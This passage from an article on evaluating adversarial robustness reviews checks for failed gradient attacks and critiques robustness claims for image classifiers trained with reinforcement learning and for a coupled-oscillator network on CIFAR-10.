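| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | A different loss |

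For example, if the best loss has improved by 2.0 over the whole run and by 0.1 in the last ten iterations, those iterations account for 5% of the improvement and the attack should continue. The evaluator checks the first two indicators on a small random sample before the main attack and the next three afterwards. If no indicator gives a warning but the attack still fails, the evaluator runs the unconstrained test on a small sample.

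Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the PGD code of four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks), which returned the last image even when only an earlier one had fooled the model.

The thresholds need some judgement. The stability check divides by the loss at the original image, so tiny absolute changes in the loss could trigger it when a model is very confident and its cross-entropy is near zero. Pintor and colleagues also caution that an attack can pass all six checks and still be weaker than another attack.

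### Reinforcement learning as a defence

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network guesses a label, at random half the time, and training makes the guess more likely if it was right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training.

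This test used an ℓ2 budget of 7.0, which is 14 times the usual 0.5 and about seven times the average radius that Liang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 images. By the logic of the huge-budget test, an accuracy of 56% at that distance is a strong sign that the attack failed.

Zou and colleagues' other results confirm this. When they created adversarial examples on the ordinary network and showed them to the one trained by reinforcement learning, its accuracy was only 8.29%. If the budget was the same, as it appears to have been, PGD had missed adversarial examples for at least 47% of the images. Under APGD with cross-entropy, the two networks were almost equal, at 16.71% and 15.42%. (The ordinary network did better here than under PGD, so this test probably used a smaller budget.)

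Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. They measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients during PGD, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. It was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and −0.2 for the one trained with reinforcement learning. Negative values can also mean that a fixed step is too long and the attack keeps overshooting, so an obvious adaptive attack to try would be one that uses a smaller step or averages the gradient over nearby points.

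Zou and colleagues' stronger claim concerns reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training. This network kept 36.27% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone, and it stayed ahead under the rest of AutoAttack, so the defence doesn't work only against plain PGD. But its gradients are also misleading, because PGD left it with 48.63% accuracy, while examples transferred from the other adversarially trained network left it with 22.56%. It was also trained for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 100, which may account for part of the gain. Zou and colleagues note that an attack designed for their networks might reveal further weaknesses.

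### A network of oscillators

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* presents a harder case, a network of coupled oscillators that start from random states and pull their neighbours towards a common direction. The network first learns to match different views of the same image, then to classify, without seeing any adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it kept 76.63% accuracy under AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with 20 EOT samples per gradient.

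The evaluation includes several of the checks above. Accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% with 10 iterations to 76.51% with 50 and 76.10% with 100, so running the same attack for longer would probably change little. Accuracy under Square Attack was 81.81%, which is higher than under the gradient attacks, as is normal. The paper rightly describes lower accuracy under Square Attack than under gradient attacks as a typical sign of gradient masking.

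But adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the AutoAttack result. This attack had no access to the oscillator network, yet it found adversarial examples that the white-box attack missed. The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks might lower accuracy further.

Surviving 70% of transferred examples is also weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks cannot disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. The paper varies the number of iterations but does not report a test with a very large budget, which would be an easy check for masking.

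The paper's own variant without randomness scored 76.81%, so the random starting states do not seem to be the source of the robustness. An evaluator could test that variant more strongly by attacking it with all of standard AutoAttack, including the targeted DLR loss, which the AutoAttack version for randomised models omits.

The other variant uses four-dimensional oscillators instead of two-dimensional ones. It classified 92.06% of clean images correctly but only 0.03% under attack, so gradient attacks work on it. Transfer attacks succeed more often when the source and target models are similar, and this variant is much more similar to the defended network than a ResNet-50 is. Adversarial examples made on it would therefore be a more demanding test of the 76.63% figure.
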